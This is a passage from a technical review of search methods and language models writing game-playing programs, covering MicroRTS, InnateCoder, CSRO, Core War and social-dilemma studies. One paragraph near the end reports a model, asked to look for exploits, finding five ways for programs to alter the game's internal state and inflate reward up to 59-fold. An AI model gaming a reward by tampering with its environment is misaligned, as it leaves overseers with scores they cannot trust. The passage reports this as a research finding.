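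2L's programs also played in the official 2023 MicroRTS competition. Moraes and Lelis organized it and entered them as a baseline, which was not eligible to win. Goodfriend reports that on the eight maps announced in advance, Mayari won 82% of its games, 2L 76% and RAISocketAI, the official winner, 72%. Mayari and 2L were about even against each other, whereas 2L had won two thirds of their games in the simulated tournament. The competition used a different set of maps, including one of 64×64 squares, which may account for some of the change.

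RAISocketAI beat 2L in 60% of their games overall. Its neural networks won at least 60% of games on each of the six smaller maps, 3% on the 32×32 map and none on the largest. Sadmine, Baier and Lelis (2024), in *Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies*, attribute the difference between maps to the language. Its commands don't allow fine control of single units, which networks learn quickly on small maps, but they make it easy to express a plan such as training stronger units and sending them across a large map.

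Sadmine and colleagues also reran 2L, FP and IBR on all three games as baselines for a new method. They left out DO, so the closest comparison in the 2023 paper has still not been repeated.

### Why the two 2023 scores cannot be compared

The win rates of Bi-S+ (up to 0.89) and 2L (0.72) don't show which method is stronger, because they come from tournaments with different entrants. COAC and Mayari entered both unchanged, and they scored 0.77 and 0.74 in Aleixo and Lelis's Bi-S tournament but 0.43 and 0.62 in the 2L tournament. The Bi-S tournament had many weak entrants, while half of the eight entrants in the 2L tournament came from self-play searches.

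The search algorithms, budgets and sets of maps differ too. Two of the maps appear in both papers, but the 2L paper gives no separate tournament results for them. The 2L tournament did not include Bi-S, although Aleixo worked on both papers. The methods could be combined, with 2L choosing the opponents and Bi-S searching for the best response to them, but neither paper tests this.

Lelis's group later used 2L in place of IBR in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024). The paper addresses a problem that no choice of opponents can solve. Many random changes to a program, such as adding a command under a condition that is never true, don't affect its behavior. The old and new programs then get the same score against every opponent, and the matches are wasted. The search therefore builds a library of program parts that behave differently from one another,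 and usually changes a program by inserting a part from the library instead of generating one at random.

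## 2024 to 2026: language models supply the programs

Moraes and Lelis measured how much of the search is wasted on changes that have no effect. They generated 50 random MicroRTS programs, changed each one in 1,000 ways, and compared the actions of the old and new programs on three maps. About 19% of the changes left every action the same. That fell to 1% when the replacement parts came from their library.

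The library came from a single run of 2L on a 24×24 map. Moraes and Lelis took every program 2L tried in that run, cut it into parts and recorded what each part would do in the same 400 game positions. If two parts chose the same actions in all 400, they kept only one. In later searches, four out of five changes used a part from the library. The rest were ordinary random changes, because the library might not cover the whole language.

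On five of six new maps, 2L with the library found much stronger programs than plain 2L after the same number of games. The two did equally well on the sixth, where simply training a ranged unit and attacking is already very strong. Reusing parts of programs through the library also worked better than starting the search from the finished program for the first map.

Averaged over the six maps, the new programs won 63% of the time against COAC, 74% against Mayari and 83% against RAISocketAI, the neural-network winner of the 2023 competition. But those three opponents had been prepared for only two of the maps. On these two, the new programs scored above 50% in every pairing except against RAISocketAI on the 9×8 map, where they won 41% of the time. Against the same opponent on the 64×64 map, they won 100%.

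Like Bi-S+, a library of this kind needs an earlier run on a similar map. A new game has no such run, but a language model can write programs from a description of the game.

### A model's program as the starting point

Sadmine and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to supply the starting program for each local search. In their system, LS-LLM, the model reads a description of the language and the opponent's program, then makes five attempts at a best response. After each attempt, it gets feedback from a match, such as ten of the actions its program took. Hill climbing starts from the best attempt, and 2L chooses the opponents.

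In Poachers and Rangers with 60 gates, LS-LLM learned to defend every gate in fewer than 20 games. In response to an attack on gate 1, the model often wrote a program that defended gates 1, 2 and 3, although defending the extra gates didn't raise the score. The model also wrote programs that made long climbs in Climbing Monkey. Both games have solutions that are obvious to a person, which makes them easy for a model with general knowledge.

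In MicroRTS, a harder test, the model's programs beat the current opponent only early in a run, but they still gave hill climbing a better starting point. On a 32×32 map, plain 2L needed about ten times as many games as LS-LLM to reach a winning rate of 60%. LS-LLM lost this advantage in two tests that Sadmine and colleagues ran on the 9×8 map. It fell behind plain 2L when they gave the functions meaningless names, even though they still explained what each one did. When they removed the match feedback, it did about as well as the methods without a model.

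### InnateCoder: cutting the model's programs into parts

Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025), in *InnateCoder*, combined the library with the language model. They don't need the model to write a good program, only one with some good parts. The procedure is:

```
before the search:
    1. give a language model the game's description and the grammar,
       and ask for a program 120 times
    2. cut every program into its parts
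    3. keep one part for each distinct behavior

for each best response that 2L needs:
    4. start from a random program
    5. make 1,000 changed copies, using library parts (60%)
       or random changes (40%)
    6. move to the best copy and return to step 5;
       if no copy is better, return to step 4
    7. after 2,000 seconds, return the best program found
```

Step 2 takes every subtree that starts at a placeholder. The program "if b1 then c1 c2" gives five parts: the whole program, b1, c1, c2, and the sequence c1 c2. Step 3 works as in the 2024 paper, with 300 to 700 game positions taken from matches in which parts of the programs play against themselves, so building the library requires no earlier run. A bare condition such as b1 gives no orders, so it has no behavior to compare and doesn't enter the library. The search can therefore change a condition only at random or as part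 of a larger piece.

In step 5, a part can replace only another part of the same grammatical type. Because 40% of the changes are random, the search can still reach every program in the language. Shares from 30% to 60% worked about equally well on the 9×8 map, while 10%, 20% and 70% were worse.

The researchers ran InnateCoder 30 times on each of four maps, from 9×8 to 64×64 squares. They compared it with ordinary hill climbing and with two versions that built the library without a language model, one taking parts from random programs and the other from the best programs of its own earlier searches. All of them used 2L to choose opponents. InnateCoder often reached a given winning rate in far fewer games than any of the others, whether its parts came from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

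The two other libraries did worse than having no library. Their parts also behaved differently from one another, so variety alone doesn't make a library useful. The parts the language model wrote did things that matter in the game, such as sending units to collect resources or training up to five workers at the base. The other versions had to find these routines by chance.

The best of the models' complete programs played poorly, which Moraes and colleagues take as evidence that the models weren't recalling finished solutions from their training data. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models, and their results don't show how well current models can write complete programs. In these experiments, GPT-3.5 was about as good a source of program parts as GPT-4o, the better model.

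The researchers compared library sizes on only one map, a 16×8 one, with ten runs of each version. Libraries of 5,000, 7,000 and 30,000 parts did about equally well, and libraries of 300, 600 and 1,400 did worse. A likely reason is that the smaller libraries lacked useful parts. In one finished program, eight of the 14 lines came from four parts that were in that run's library of 5,000 but missing from another run's library of 1,400. The researchers suggest that beyond 5,000 parts, the share that affects the result stays roughly constant, so a larger library neither helps nor hurts.

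### Against the competition winners

For a test against outside opponents, the researchers picked nine of the 30 programs at random and played them against the three competition winners on all four maps. The table shows the average winning rates in percent:

| Source of the parts | COAC | Mayari | RAISocketAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.75 | 71.25 | 36.25 | 53.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.79 | 58.17 | 70.00 | 57.32 |
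| Both | 70.14 | 46.39 | 72.92 | 63.15 |

Using both models' programs gave the best average result but the worst against Mayari. Moraes and colleagues attribute this to self-play, which prepares a program for the opponents it meets, all written in the same language. COAC, Mayari and RAISocketAI are not written in it, so a program can improve against every opponent in its own run and get worse against one of these three. 2L can't correct this, because it chooses only among opponents that the run has already found.

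Chance may also explain some of the differences. Each row has only nine programs and no error margins, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 36% and 70% against RAISocketAI comes from the choice of model. The combined version also had twice as many programs to cut up, so its higher average doesn't show that mixing models helps.

The average of 63% is lower than the 73% that Moraes and Lelis reported in 2024, but the difference is weak evidence about which method is better. Each 2024 program was the best of six runs, and the programs played on a different set of maps, most of which their opponents had not prepared for.

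Neural networks have similar trouble with unfamiliar opponents. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* reports October 2026 experiments with a MicroRTS network trained partly by self-play. The network won 55% of its games against one of the two strongest opponents held out of training and 1% against the other. A second system, with the same training budget, could also switch between plans such as "train heavy units" based on what it saw the opponent do. It won 97% and 34% of its games against the same two opponents. InnateCoder's programs can respond to an opponent only through the conditions written into them during the search.

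### Telling the model about its opponents

InnateCoder calls the model only before the search. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CSRO, a Google DeepMind method in which a model writes every best response. Marc Lanctot, who led the work on PSRO, also helped develop CSRO. CSRO keeps PSRO's growing table and equilibrium weights, but Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new strategy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the opponents' source code or short descriptions of it written by a model.

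CSRO builds on LLM-PSRO, which Bachrach and colleagues published in 2025. In LLM-PSRO, a model reads its opponents' full source code and writes several programs, and the best one joins the table. CSRO can also send a losing program back to the model with its score, up to ten times, or pass it to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a model to mutate many programs in parallel.

The main test is rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws. Playing at random can't lose on average, but it can't take advantage of a predictable opponent either. Hennes and colleagues ran CSRO for 20 rounds and played the resulting mixture of programs against 43 bots written by people, most of them for two programming competitions. Their aggregate score is the average result minus the heaviest average loss to any one bot:

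```
no information on opponents:   135.3 − 614.2  =  −478.9
descriptions of opponents:     130.2 −  66.7  =    63.5
```

In both cases the model wrote each program in a single attempt. The average results are almost the same, so the model could write a program that beat most of the bots in the table without knowing anything about them. Information about the bots reduced the worst defeat from 614 points to 67. A good choice of opponents is supposed to prevent such heavy defeats.

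Hennes and colleagues also varied which opponents the prompt included. They showed the model all of them, the five with the most weight in the equilibrium, or only those above a minimum weight. The aggregate scores were:

| Opponents shown | Code, one attempt | Descriptions, one attempt | Code, with revisions | Descriptions, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −54.3 | 63.5 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
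| Top five | 30.9 | 55.8 | 122.1 | −44.3 |
| Above a minimum weight | 7.4 | 46.9 | −125.8 | −26.4 |

The top five did better than the minimum weight in three of the four columns. Each entry is based on five runs, and only the difference for code with revisions is large compared with the variation between runs. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the latest successful program. In that case, a minimum weight leaves the model with information about only one opponent, and it writes a program that beats that opponent but loses to others.

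DO has the same fault in the 2L paper's five-gate example. Hennes and colleagues don't cite that paper and seem to have found the problem independently. Their remedy is also simpler. It keeps the five opponents with the most weight, whereas 2L keeps as many as it needs to beat the candidates from the last search. If one opponent has all the weight, the other four in the top five are chosen from programs that all have zero weight, so the weights give no basis for choosing among them.

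Another difference between the remedies is that 2L changes the opponents that determine a candidate's score, while CSRO's filter changes only the model's input. CSRO still revises programs to improve their score against the equilibrium mixture. A language model can tailor a program to an opponent described in its input even if that opponent doesn't affect the score, which hill climbing can't do.

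In a repeated version of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, better searches for each response reduced losses more clearly. Against an equilibrium strategy, CSRO lost an average of 19.6 points per match when it generated each response in a single attempt, 9.8 when it revised its responses, and 4.4 when it searched with AlphaEvolve. PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4.

### A growing history of opponents in Core War

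In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a program must face more and more of its predecessors. They used Core War, a game from 1984 in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. GPT-4.1 mini writes the programs and proposes changes to them. Each round searches for a program that does well in a battle with the earlier champions, and the best one found joins them. This is close to FP, except that the opponents all fight in the same battle.

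As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues trained separate programs against each of 294 programs written by people. Of the human-written programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one of the new programs. But training against one opponent produced specialists, and a single new program beat or tied only 28% of the human-written programs on average.

The researchers then ran 96 searches over several rounds and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. The share of these programs that a champion could beat or tie rose from round to round, even when each new program faced only the latest champion, as in IBR. The improvement therefore doesn't depend entirely on keeping old champions as opponents. However, every round began with all the old champions in its pool of programs to modify, much as Bi-S's library keeps earlier programs available.

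A longer history had a clearer effect on cycles, in which program a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The number of cycles fell by 77% when programs faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one. FP has the same advantage over IBR in Poachers and Rangers, a much simpler game. Kumar and colleagues didn't try dropping redundant opponents, so their results don't show whether a selection like 2L's would have done as well with fewer.

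Their search also resembles Bi-S in using features. It sorts programs by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they access, and keeps the best program in each category. It can therefore keep a poor program that behaves unusually, which may later lead to a good one. When the researchers put all programs in a single category, the search did markedly worse. Unlike Bi-S, this method doesn't aim for particular feature values.

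### More feedback than a score

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked whether a language model writes better programs if it is given more than the score. The study used two social dilemmas, games in which ten players can all do well if they cooperate. In Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily remove one another from play. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone gives up some reward to clean a river. All ten players run the same Python program.

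Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a first program and revised it three times. With sparse feedback, the model saw its last program and the average reward. With dense feedback, it also saw four measures and their definitions: efficiency, equality between players, sustainability (how late in the game players are still collecting rewards) and peace (how many players are in play). The instruction was to maximize reward in both cases. Gallego made three runs of each version and reports the total reward per step:

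| Game and model | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

Dense feedback helped in Cleanup and made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego's explanation is that two opposite mistakes in Cleanup can earn the same reward. With too few cleaners, the apples stop growing and sustainability falls. With too many, the reward lost to cleaning exceeds the reward from the extra apples, and equality falls. The model can therefore use the sustainability and equality measures to tell whether to add or remove cleaners. In Gathering, the reward alone already indicates how to improve the program. The explanation fits the programs, since those written with dense feedback adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution, while the others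 used fixed roles. But the evidence is weak, because each version had only three runs and the ranges of results for Gemini in Cleanup overlap.

The extra measures serve much the same purpose as the features in Bi-S, and matter most when the score can't separate the candidates. Efficiency can't have helped here, though, because it is just the average reward on a different scale.

Bi-S compares programs with a learned target, whereas Gallego's models infer from the definitions what a low value means and which part of the program to change. Cleanup and Gathering also reward cooperation, so the result may not hold in zero-sum games, where the right change depends on the opponent.

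Tracking other measures besides the reward doesn't protect against cheating. In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it found five ways for a program to alter the game. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and improved the social measures too. The programs could do this because they were written in Python and had access to the game's internal state. MicroRTS's small language has no commands for such changes.

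### Newer models on their own

Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, compared a coding agent with systematic search on 14 games, from mowing a lawn to football. Both had to write programs in the same small language. The search ran on one laptop processor and tried short programs in order of size. It skipped forms that duplicate others, such as "if not b then x else y", which is the same as "if b then y else x". Inspecting the code in this way removes some of the waste that Moraes and Lelis found by running programs.

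The plain search often did better than the coding agent alone, and a combination did much better than either. In the combination, the agent writes the outline of a program, and the search fills its gaps by testing short expressions in the game. InnateCoder reverses these roles, with the model supplying the parts and the search putting them together.

Competition results are less systematic because they depend on who enters. *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* (Lucas, 2026) reported in June that programs evolved with language models had not yet done as well in the Planet Wars strategy contest as human-designed entries and reinforcement learning. The best evolved program had come third in September 2025.

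In the *MicroRTS LLM Competition* (2026), each language model plays against six reference programs, including COAC, WorkerRush and LightRush, on 8×8 and 16×16 maps. The six do not include Mayari or RAISocketAI, and the contest leaves out the large maps on which Lelis's programs did best against neural networks.
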